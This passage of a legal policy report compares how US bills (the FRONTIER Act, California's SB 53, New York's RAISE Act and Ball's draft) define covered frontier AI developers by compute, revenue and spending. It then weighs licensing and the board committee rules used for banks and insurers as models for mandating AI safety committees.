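These are three-year totals, so the revenue condition for the large tier is low, and a developer that earned $17 million a year would meet it. The spending condition averages about $333 million a year. Developers must recalculate on the first day of each month, and a company that newly qualifies generally has 90 days to publish its safety framework, so the bill would cover fast-growing developers much sooner than SB 53 does. The three-year period also delays a developer's exit. If a company spent $50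 million a month for two years and then stopped, its total would stay at or above $1 billion for another 16 months. A board mandate that used this test would therefore have less need for a separate waiting period.

AI-related development expenditures are amounts "paid or incurred" for "artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", whether the company treats them as an immediate expense or as an investment. If a developer buys $1.5 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years, its accounts show an expense of $300 million in the first year, but the whole purchase can count at once under the bill to the extent that the chips are for development. The list does not include the cost of running finished models for customers, so a developer that uses one data center for both development and customer use would have to divide the center's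 costs between the two.

Counting security and evaluation as development spending gives companies an incentive to postpone safety tests. A company with $990 million in other development spending would enter the large tier if it spent $10 million more on safety tests, and it could stay out by postponing them. The amounts are small relative to the total, but a drafter could remove the incentive by excluding safety work from the definition.

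The federal bill's definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a mistake. SB 53 covers control "directly or indirectly", but the federal bill covers only an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its developer directly. A court might assume that Congress meant to include direct owners, but a developer facing a large penalty would have reason to argue otherwise.

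#### Thresholds that can only rise

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only upward. The official must review them at least every two years, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The bill requires the official to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, accounting for better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation.

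A dollar threshold may need to rise with inflation, but it may also need to fall as algorithms improve, just as a compute threshold may. If the law allows only increases, and a $300 million research program could produce in 2029 what had needed $1 billion in 2026, the official would have to leave the threshold where it was and wait for Congress to act. Allowing only increases protects small companies from an agency that wants more power, but it assumes that dangerous systems will always be expensive to build.

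LegiScan dates the bill's introduction to 23 July 2026, when the House referred it to the Committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. It was still awaiting action in September. If it became law, its provisions on state law could displace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

#### The draft that came before

Seven weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a discussion draft with a simpler test that does not consider AI spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. For a large frontier developer, the revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California.

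Under this draft, a laboratory with no revenue would not be a frontier developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be in the lowest tier, which has no revenue condition, so it would have to publish a report when it released a model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. It could still avoid the safety framework and the annual audit, because a developer must meet a revenue condition to be in the higher tiers, however much it spends. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, slightly obscures this condition by describing the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures".

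### Regulating companies instead of models

The case for using spending comes mainly from Dean Ball, an analyst who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the law should regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than models selected by training compute or particular uses of AI. They suggest using a company's total spending on AI research and development as the trigger, for example about $1 billion a year.

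Proponents of a spending threshold argue that compute thresholds can miss the gains developers now get from longer reasoning and distillation. They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a developer operates rather than from any single model. A developer may have poor defenses against theft, use unreleased systems carelessly in its own research, or ignore warnings from its staff. A law that regulates models one at a time can miss these organizational faults. Banking regulators have long supervised whole companies as well as the products they sell. A high spending threshold also exempts startups and universities.

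The argument suits a board mandate even better than the disclosure laws others have applied it to, because a board oversees a company and the law would not need to connect the board to a particular model. Total spending would also include the experiments that the European Commission leaves out of its compute total. A company that spends $1 billion on research can also afford three independent directors.

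Critics can reply that cheap models may be dangerous too. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones the bill covered. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces his message. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not present their approach as the only regulation AI needs, and a separate law could cover, for example, small models for designing viruses. That answer is weaker for a general-purpose laboratory that reaches the frontier cheaply, because the spending test would not require it to have a board committee, even though one would be useful there.

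The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto concluded that monetary cost is difficult to calibrate across developers, and preferred compute as a first filter. One laboratory can spend far less than another on the same work if it has cheaper engineers, builds its own chips or gets discounted computing power from an investor. New York's use of market prices would have corrected for differences in chip prices but not in engineers' pay.

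#### Ball's draft statute

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) puts the idea into legal text. It would require a developer to publish a safety framework once the developer and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over 36 months. It has no compute threshold or revenue condition. The framework would have to describe, among many other things, "how board-level or equivalent oversight is informed". This addresses boards more directly than SB 53's reference to internal governance, but it still only requires the developer to describe its practices.

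Ball's draft counts only spending that is predominantly for frontier AI, which it defines as work on systems meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI of any kind. Ball's narrower wording would exclude a carmaker's driverless program, but it would also lead to arguments about what a research team intended.

It also defines control, which the other texts do not. One entity controls another if it has 25 percent of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the governing body, or otherwise has a controlling influence. The wording resembles the test in the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, under which a company that acquires a quarter of a bank's voting shares comes under federal supervision. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but four investors with 25 percent each would all control the same startup, even though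 any three could outvote the fourth.

### Five test cases

The definitions give different answers for companies with unusual finances. Suppose that each of these five companies has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations:

- A laboratory has spent $4 billion in three years and has never sold anything.
- A laboratory with $20 million in annual revenue spends $300 million a year. The investment fund that controls it collects $700 million a year in fees.
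- A retail group with $100 billion in annual revenue has spent $400 million on one frontier model and $900 million on warehouse robots and product recommendations over three years.
- A startup with $100 million in annual revenue spends $200 million a year. A technology company with vast revenue and AI spending holds 30 percent of its votes.
- A developer with $900 million in annual revenue splits in two. The laboratory, which has spent $2 billion in three years, keeps $60 million a year in license fees, and a sales company keeps the rest. Thousands of shareholders own both, and nobody controls either.

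The table shows which of them would have the main duties under each text.

| Company | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, large tier | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big spender with no revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Laboratory owned by a fund | Yes | No, at $900 million | No, at $900 million |
| Retail group | Yes | Yes, at $1.3 billion | No, at $400 million |
| Startup with a 30 percent investor | Only if 30 percent is control | Only if 30 percent is control | Yes |
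| Laboratory split from its sales company | No | Yes | Yes |

The upper tier of the Great American AI Act draft gives the same answers as SB 53.

#### The big spender

None of the bills define revenue, so it is unclear whether the first laboratory has any. If it keeps an average of $2 billion in the bank at 4 percent, it earns $80 million a year in interest, or $240 million over three years. Company accounts normally show interest separately from revenue, but federal tax rules include it in gross receipts. If interest counted as revenue, the FRONTIER Act would cover the laboratory because of interest on investors' money it had not yet spent. A statute should define revenue, and should not need to rely on interest income to reach a company that has spent $4 billion.

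#### The fund's laboratory

California adds the fund's fees to the laboratory's revenue, which takes the total to $720 million. It would also add the sales of any other business the fund controlled, so a supermarket chain's sales could make the laboratory a large frontier developer. Counting these sales is defensible if the revenue test is meant to show who can afford to comply, because the owner could pay. But they are a poor guide to whether the laboratory is dangerous. DeepSeek has a similar structure, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer. The law would have to specify whether a fund's revenue includes its investment gains or only its fees.

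#### The retail group

The question here is whether ordinary AI work should count. The FRONTIER Act covers the group only because of its work on robots and recommendations, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Ball's draft leaves the group out, although the group's frontier model could do as much harm as one from a specialist laboratory. California covers the group based on revenue alone. California's approach seems the best of the three for a board mandate, because the group has trained a frontier model and a committee would cost it very little.

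#### The 30 percent investor

Existing laws set different thresholds for control. Federal merger rules generally set it at half of the voting shares, and the banking statute at a quarter. Under the audit committee rule's safe harbor, a shareholder with 10 percent or less does not count as an affiliate unless they are also an executive. Under a general test of control, a 30 percent holder might control a company whose other shares are widely scattered but have little say in one whose founders hold 60 percent.

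Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's business after its October 2025 restructuring, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. Applying Ball's test would require deciding whether shares without the power to elect directors are "voting interests". Investors can stay below the test's percentage threshold by taking non-voting shares, as Anthropic's business partners did at its IPO. Such investors might still have a controlling influence if the developer depended on their chips.

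The statute should also treat control differently when measuring a company's resources and when deciding which boards must form a safety committee. Adding a 30 percent investor's revenue to a startup's is a way of measuring the startup's resources, but the investor's own board shouldn't have to form a safety committee for a company it can't direct. That duty makes sense only for a parent with a majority of the votes or the power to appoint most of the startup's board.

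#### The split

If the same founders controlled both companies after the split, each of these laws would count them together. Affiliate rules fail when control is dispersed, because the two companies then have the same owners but no common controller. The split moves $840 million in revenue out of the laboratory with only paperwork. Spending is harder to move, because somebody has to pay for the chips and researchers where the work takes place. The sales company could pay for the computing power directly, however, so the law should count money spent on a developer's behalf.

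New York's original bill, A. 6453, contained a stronger remedy. It required courts to ignore the boundaries between affiliated companies that had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability. The clause dealt with who paid penalties, but a similar one could determine which companies the law covers, and could extend to companies that were affiliates before the split.

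#### Either measure instead of both

A law would close most of the gaps in the table if it covered developers that meet either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold, as Anthropic's 2025 proposal did. If the thresholds were California's $500 million in revenue and the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion in AI spending, four of the five companies would need a committee. Whether the startup needed one would still depend on the definition of control. The compute threshold would still exclude any business that had not trained a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's revenue condition protects nonprofit laboratories and young companies funded by investors, but those that spend $1 billion are not small.

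### Where actual developers stand

SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding year, so 2025 revenue determined which developers were large in 2026. Alphabet's was about $400 billion and OpenAI's about $13 billion. Both were far above the $500 million threshold, and both would also have exceeded a threshold of $100 million or $1 billion. The increase to $500 million probably changed nothing for established American developers, but it matters for newcomers.

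xAI shows what the affiliate rule adds. Bloomberg reported that the company had revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025 and used up about $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year. At that rate its AI business alone would have stayed below $500 million. But it had merged with the social network X in March, and Elon Musk also controlled SpaceX, which earned billions. With its affiliates, xAI was far above the line.

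OpenAI would be in the FRONTIER Act's very large tier based on its 2024 and 2025 figures alone. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported $6.7 billion in research and development costs for the first half of 2025. These total about $11.7 billion over 18 months, all within the 36 months before December 2026. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 2025 was more than $16 billion, over three times the tier's requirement.

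Anthropic's figures from early 2026 were harder to classify. In March, Krishna Rao told a court that the company had earned more than $5 billion since it began selling its models, and had spent more than $10 billion on training them and running them for customers. The very large tier uses the same two amounts as its thresholds. Only development spending counts toward the second, but Rao's figure also included the cost of serving customers, so it was not enough to determine whether Anthropic had met the spending condition. The company has grown so quickly since then that it has very probably passed both thresholds.

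Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. It would come under Ball's draft once it had spent $1 billion, but it would escape the main duties in California, in New York and under the FRONTIER Act. The prospectus of MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, shows revenue of about $87 million and research costs of about $440 million from January 2023 to September 2025. MiniMax would have met the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition for the large tier, but its spending was less than half of what the bill requires. A spending test tends to favor developers with low costs, whether or not their models are less capable.

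### Checking the figures

Anyone can look up Alphabet's revenue, but OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines do not have to publish accounts. The figures above for private companies come from press reports, estimates and a court filing. Large private companies usually pay for an audit because lenders and investors want one, but regulators and the public have no general right to see it. In Germany, private companies must file accounts in a public register, and employees know roughly how many colleagues they have. A works council or trade union that thinks a company has passed a threshold can ask a court to rule on how its board should be composed. People harmed by an AI model would lack the information and the legal standing to do the same.

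Revenue is much easier to check than AI spending, which even public companies' accounts may not show. Alphabet, for example, reported about $49 billion in research and development costs for 2024 without breaking out AI. A law that covers developers based on their AI spending therefore needs an official definition of that spending and separate figures for it.

None of the current laws or bills requires a developer to report the numbers that decide its status. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to file a statement with their names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The FRONTIER Act requires nearly the same information. New York's regulator may ask for more, which could include revenue, but only a developer that already counts as large has to file. A company that wrongly places itself below the threshold files nothing,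 so the regulator may never know to check.

The penalties for failing to file are small. New York's is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. The FRONTIER Act's is $10,000 a day.

During drafting, New York dropped a better arrangement in A. 6453, which would have required large developers to report the total cost of their computing power to the attorney general every year. The bill capped penalties at 5 percent of the reported cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, which gave developers an incentive to underreport. An amended text from the New York State Senate removed that incentive by replacing the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. But it also dropped the annual report, although the definition of a large developer still depended on computing cost.

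Ball's draft relies on accounts that a private developer might not have. It counts spending recognized under standard American accounting rules, and gives a newly covered company 120 days from the date the threshold is "first recognized in the developer's audited financial statements". A company with no audited statements could argue that the 120 days had never begun. For a company that is audited annually, they might not begin until months after it had spent the money.

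A board mandate based on size therefore needs a reporting duty that begins well below its own threshold. The law could require an annual statement from every company that has trained or plans to train a frontier model, and from any company whose AI spending has reached half the threshold. The spending test would catch a developer before it assembled the computing power for a frontier model. Each statement would list the company's revenue, AI spending and affiliates, with the calculation attached. The chief financial officer could certify the figures, and an outside accountant could check them. Federal merger law already makes private companies disclose their sales and assets confidentially when they propose a large deal. The regulator would also need power to demand records from cloud companies and investors, because otherwise it would have to rely on the developer's own account of whether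 it had spent $990 million or $1.1 billion.

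## Defining covered developers by licence

A developer that wrongly thinks it is too small to be covered by a law like SB 53 can keep operating without telling the government. Under a licensing law, by contrast, an activity is illegal until the government permits it, so a company must seek permission before it starts. The government can attach conditions to that permission, such as having a board committee. A company that dissolved its committee could then lose the right to do the work at all, which is at least as serious as losing a stock market listing. The condition applies to any company that does the licensed activity, whether it is listed, private or controlled by a nonprofit.

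American banks and insurers already have committee rules of this kind, and many of the companies they bind have no public shareholders.

### Audit committees at banks and insurers

A bank needs a charter from a state or the federal government, and nearly every bank that takes deposits from the public also needs insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency. In 1991, eleven years before Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress added section 36 to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The section requires insured banks above a certain size to have an annual outside audit and an audit committee.

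As at a listed company, the committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside accountant. Under the current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Audit committees*, every member must be an outside director, meaning someone who is not an officer or employee of the bank or an affiliate and was not one in the previous fiscal year. The other requirements depend on the bank's total assets:

- From $1 billion to just under $5 billion, a majority of the members must also be independent of management, which rules out directors with other close ties such as large consulting fees.
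- From $5 billion, all of them must be. Above that size the committee also needs members with financial expertise and access to its own lawyers, and it can't include the bank's large customers.

These thresholds rose sharply on 1 January 2026, from $500 million for the first tier and $1 billion for the second. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* estimates that the change freed nearly 800 banks from the audit and committee rules. Small rural banks had complained that they struggled to find people able and willing to serve. The thresholds will now rise with inflation, usually every two years.

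The committee requirement comes from a regulation that applies to every insured bank of a certain size, not from each bank's charter. The FDIC can still end the insurance of a bank that breaks its regulations, and few banks could survive that. Regulators nearly always start with orders and fines.

Insurers need a licence from each state where they do business. The state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), publishes a Model Audit Rule that the states adopt as law. The rule measures an insurer's size by its premiums, which is close to a revenue test. In Washington State's version, *WAC 284-07-213*, an insurer with up to $300 million in annual premiums may have an audit committee with no independent members. Above $300 million, at least half the members must be independent, and above $500 million, at least three-quarters.

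The model rule exempts insurers that already comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley committee rule, so it mainly affects private insurers and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders and have no shares to list. When the NAIC (2022) reviewed the premium threshold, it counted 1,646 insurers in publicly traded groups and separately reported non-public insurers with premiums above $500 million.

### Risk committees at large banking groups

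After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered requiring board risk committees and had to choose between the two approaches this report compares. Wishnick recounts in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* that Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell wanted the committees at public companies in every industry, under SEC rules, to protect shareholders. Senator Christopher Dodd wanted them only at large financial institutions, whose failures had hurt people with no contract to protect them. Congress adopted Dodd's approach and assigned the rule-writing to the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks.

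Even so, the statute kept a listing test. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, requires a risk committee only at a bank holding company that is "publicly traded" and has at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023), also covers unlisted groups of that size. It requires the committee's chair to be independent, and a group with no listed securities must satisfy the Federal Reserve that its chair would meet a stock exchange's standard. A drafter who wanted to apply the Sarbanes-Oxley definition of independence to private AI developers could copy the clause on unlisted groups.

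| Committee rule | Where independence requirements begin | Members who must be independent | Does it bind private companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee | Any listed company | All | No |
| Audit committee at insured banks | $1 billion in assets | A majority, or all from $5 billion | Yes |
| Audit committee at insurers (Washington State) | Above $300 million in premiums | Half, or three-quarters above $500 million | Yes |
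| Risk committee under section 165(h) itself | $50 billion in assets | A number the Federal Reserve chooses | No |
| Risk committee under the Federal Reserve's rule | $50 billion in assets | The chair | Yes |

The risk committee is the closest existing model for a safety committee, because both are meant to protect people outside the company. Risk committees performed poorly in the two cases that Wishnick examines. Silicon Valley Bank's committee tolerated breaches of the bank's risk limits and approved transactions that left it more exposed to rising interest rates. The bank collapsed in 2023, costing the deposit insurance fund about $16 billion. Credit Suisse's American risk committee allowed lending so reckless that the bank lost $5.5 billion on one rich investor's family office.

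Two failures do not show how many losses the committees prevented at other banks. But Wishnick's explanation also applies to AI. Shareholders gain from risks whose worst losses fall on the public, and the Federal Reserve never told the committees to put the public first. Its rule requires them to approve policies, meet every quarter and keep records. A committee can do all of that and still let the bank take risks that benefit only its shareholders. A safety statute would therefore have to state whose interests the committee serves, as the attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI do.

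### Licences, registration, notification and blocking

Licensing gives a government more leverage over a company's board than most other ways of controlling an activity, though people often call any strict AI law a licensing scheme.

A company that needs a licence may not begin until an authority approves. The company has to show that it is fit, and the authority can refuse, add conditions or later withdraw approval. With registration, the company files its details and can go ahead without waiting for an answer. With notification, the company only has to report a particular event, such as a large training run or a serious accident.

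Under a power to block, by contrast, the activity is legal until the government intervenes. The government usually has to show that a particular product is dangerous, and the company may have done nothing wrong before that point.

Only licensing has a built-in step at which the government can examine a company's board before the work begins. The government can ask on a registration form whether a company has a safety committee, but a company that answers no can still be registered. A blocking order applies to one model, and the government usually issues it when that model is nearly ready. A legislature could add a committee rule to either of these tools, but it would then need a separate penalty for breaking that rule.

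### The proposals for AI

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a licensing system, which Congress never enacted. An independent oversight body would have licensed developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The framework did not mention a board committee, but it could easily have added one to those conditions.

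Two years later, the same senators introduced a milder bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without joining would be fined at least $1 million a day.

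The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before it goes on sale, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. The Department of Energy would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but a developer that had cooperated could release the model however bad the results were. The bill mentions licensing only as something the Secretary of Energy should consider when recommending a permanent system to Congress, within 360 days. A company could meet all the bill's requirements without changing its board.

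#### The Senate draft of September 2026

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the government block the release of certain AI models it judged unsafe. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) first reported the talks, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the terms. A developer could challenge the government's decision in federal court. Developers of the most capable models would also owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they published no text.

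According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also considering whether the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft might have affected boards through this power, because a developer could point to an independent safety committee as proof. If regulators came to expect such a committee, most developers would probably form one. But the power would only encourage committees, not require them, since a developer could offer other evidence.

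Gold (2026) reported on 11 September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that senators in the talks disagreed about how far the bill should go, and one dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether a bipartisan bill would appear before the November election. By early October the Commerce Committee's top Democrat had published her own framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

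#### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act uses most of these tools. According to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office, large developers register with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who keeps a public list of them. All frontier developers must notify the government of critical safety incidents. The bill licenses the outside organizations that assess the very largest developers, but not the developers themselves.

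These verifiers judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Verifiers can see unredacted records at any time, and one that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

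Congress could create a board mandate indirectly through the rules for verifiers' licences, which the Under Secretary writes. It could forbid licensed verifiers to accept work from any developer unless an independent committee of the developer's board had hired them. A very large developer can't operate legally without a verifier, so it would have to form the committee. Similarly, Sarbanes-Oxley requires an accounting firm to register with a federal oversight board before it audits a public company, and requires the company's audit committee to hire the firm.

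| Proposal | Who needs approval in advance? | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | The developer | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Nobody, but the developer must take part in testing | Only if the developer does not take part |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Nobody, as far as reported | Yes, subject to a challenge in court |
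| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | The outside verifier | Yes, by a temporary order |

### Who would need a licence?

The main objection to using licensing to settle coverage is that the law must still define which developers need a licence. A bank is easy to recognize because it takes deposits, but thousands of companies train AI models, and most of those models are harmless. The 2025 bill used the same compute threshold as SB 53. A law could use spending instead, with the accounting problems that brings. A test based on a model's capabilities would fit the danger best, but it could not decide who needs a licence to begin training, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

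Licensing also has the problem of the silent developer, because a company that believes it is below the threshold will not apply for a licence. Even in banking, where the regulated activity is clear, the committee rules depend on asset thresholds.

Defenders of licensing can answer that a legislature has to get a fixed threshold right in advance, while a licensing authority can correct it later and make exceptions. Bank and insurance regulators have several such powers. Section 36 lets the FDIC set the asset threshold for banks at any figure of $150 million or more, so the 2026 increases needed no vote in Congress. The FDIC and other bank regulators can excuse a bank in the lower tier from having a majority of independent committee members if it can't recruit them. In Washington State, the insurance commissioner can require a more independent committee at a troubled insurer, even one below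 the premium thresholds. The Federal Reserve can apply its stricter standards by order to a single banking group with at least $100 billion in assets, after considering how complex and risky it is.

An AI regulator with such powers could require a 20-person laboratory with an unusually capable model to have a committee. It could also exempt a company like Aramco, which crossed the EU's compute threshold without being a leading developer.

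Regulators can also use their discretion to narrow a rule. The FDIC raised the threshold for a fully independent committee from $1 billion, set in 2005, to $5 billion, partly to keep its strictest requirements applying to about the same share of banks as before. Adjusting for inflation alone would have raised the threshold to roughly $1.7 billion. Dodd-Frank also lets a council of regulators place individual nonbank financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council designated four, but a court overturned one designation and the council had withdrawn the others by 2018. Wishnick found none in force in March 2026.

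The current AI bills would give regulators much less freedom. Under the 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the thresholds could rise but not fall.

A better arrangement would copy the structure of section 36. Congress could set a low compute threshold, and any company planning to cross it would file a short notice. The regulator would then have, say, 60 days to decide whether the company needed a full licence and a board committee, based on its spending, earlier models and release plans. The threshold would still be arbitrary, but a harmless company caught by it would face only some paperwork.

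### Protecting incumbents and slowing releases

When Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he favored a licensing agency for the most capable models, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. A company that already has lawyers, a safety staff and well-known directors can satisfy a regulator more easily than a new one. The complaints from rural banks show that even a committee requirement can be hard for a small organization to meet.

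Banking law reduces this problem mainly by exempting small banks and giving growing ones time. A banking group that reaches $50 billion in assets does not need a risk committee until the ninth quarter afterward, more than two years later. Neither approach suits AI very well, because a small laboratory may be dangerous and a developer can release several generations of models in two years. A provisional licence would be a better compromise. It could let a new laboratory start training models while it recruited the rest of its committee.

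How much a licence would slow releases depends on whether the government licenses each model or the company. If every model needed approval, a backlog at the agency could hold up all the leading developers at once, along with security fixes and other useful improvements. If it licensed the company, the developer would need approval only once and could then release new models, as a bank can offer a new kind of account. A board mandate needs only a company licence, because the committee stays in place from one model to the next. The law could also treat an application as approved if the regulator failed to answer by a deadline, although that would reward applicants for overwhelming a small agency.

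Withdrawing a company licence from a developer whose models run in hospitals, banks and government offices could do great harm, and the developer would know that. Regulators therefore need smaller penalties that they would be willing to use, such as a ban on new training runs while existing models stay available.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is high in AI because a few companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and officials may hope to work for one of them later. Licensing also gives an agency more to concede to companies than keeping a public register does.

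Wishnick's account of the Federal Reserve shows a less obvious version of the problem, in which he found no corrupt bargain. He suggests that the agency was wary of intervening in boardrooms, for institutional and political reasons, and that it shared the usual assumption that boards exist to serve shareholders. An AI agency could behave the same way, approving any committee that met regularly. Congress could guard against this by writing the committee's purpose and its power to stop a release into the statute, so that neither depended on the agency's enthusiasm.

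Licensed verifiers face a different conflict of interest, because each one depends on the developer it assesses for its income. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. That publicity may help, but Congress would have to act on the reports. Having an independent board committee choose the verifier would also help.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

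A government can close a bank's branches when it withdraws the bank's licence, but withdrawing a developer's licence does nothing about copies of published model weights that other people hold. Supporters of open models fear that a regulator would refuse permission to publish weights, or that small groups without a board would never qualify for a licence.

The 2025 bill treats an open-source release as a deployment, so the developer would have to join the testing program before publication, after which controls can't work. A board mandate could do the same by requiring the safety committee to approve any release of weights. This would call for more care with open models without banning them, since the committee could still approve a release. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, so a licensing law that copied this wording would need a minimum size for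 modifications, like the EU's one-third rule.

A foreign developer can avoid an American licence to train models by training them elsewhere. Banking law attaches conditions to foreign companies' business in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Foreign Banking Organizations* applies from $50 billion in total assets, the same threshold as for American groups. A foreign bank in the lowest tier must certify every year that a committee of its global board oversees the risks of its American operations. When the Federal Reserve applies Dodd-Frank's main standards to a foreign bank, it must also consider whether the bank's home country already applies comparable ones.

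An AI law could likewise require a foreign developer to have a safety committee before it sold access to its models in the United States, and could accept an equivalent committee formed under foreign law. This would give Mistral or DeepSeek a reason to comply if it wanted American customers. The requirement would have little effect on a developer that published its weights abroad for free, because Americans could download the model without the developer doing business in the country. A licence could then bind only the American companies that hosted or sold the model, and their committees would have had no say in how the developer trained it.

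## Which legislature can regulate a company's board

Congress almost certainly has the power to reorganize the boards of frontier developers. States have that power over the companies they incorporate, but the internal affairs doctrine makes their power over other companies doubtful, however precisely a law defines the developers it covers.

### The internal affairs doctrine

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation determines how shareholders elect directors, what duties the directors owe and what a board committee may decide. The doctrine exists because a company has only one board, which could face conflicting demands if every state where the company did business could dictate who sat on the board.

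Companies can incorporate in a state where they have no offices, and most of the leading American developers have done so. The table shows where each developer was incorporated in early 2026.

| Developer | State of incorporation | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Delaware | Mountain View, California |
| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco, California |
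| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco, California |
| Amazon | Delaware | Seattle, Washington |
| Microsoft | Washington | Redmond, Washington |
| SpaceX | Texas | Starbase, Texas |

Four of the seven have their headquarters in California, but none is incorporated in California or New York, the two states with the best-known frontier AI laws.

The Supreme Court endorsed the reasoning behind the doctrine in *CTS v. Dynamics Corporation of America* (1987). Dynamics owned 9.6 percent of CTS, an Indiana company, and offered to buy enough shares to reach 27.5 percent. Under an Indiana law, a buyer with such a large stake could vote the new shares only if the other shareholders agreed. Dynamics argued that the law obstructed interstate commerce by discouraging takeovers, but the Court upheld it six to three. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that if each state regulated voting rights only in the corporations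 it had created, each company would be subject to only one state's law.

Delaware could therefore require safety committees at Delaware corporations with little risk of a challenge under the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over interstate trade and limits how far states may burden it. The Supreme Court did not decide in *CTS* whether California could impose the same rule on a Delaware corporation, because Indiana's law applied only to Indiana corporations.

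### Section 2115 and *VantagePoint*

Since the 1970s, California has claimed the power to regulate the boards of some companies incorporated elsewhere. Section 2115 of its Corporations Code applies to such a company if holders with California addresses own more than half of its voting shares and the California portions of its property, payroll and sales average more than half. *Trap for the Unwary* (2005) calls a company that meets both conditions a "quasi-California corporation" and warns that it may be unable to tell which state's law to follow.

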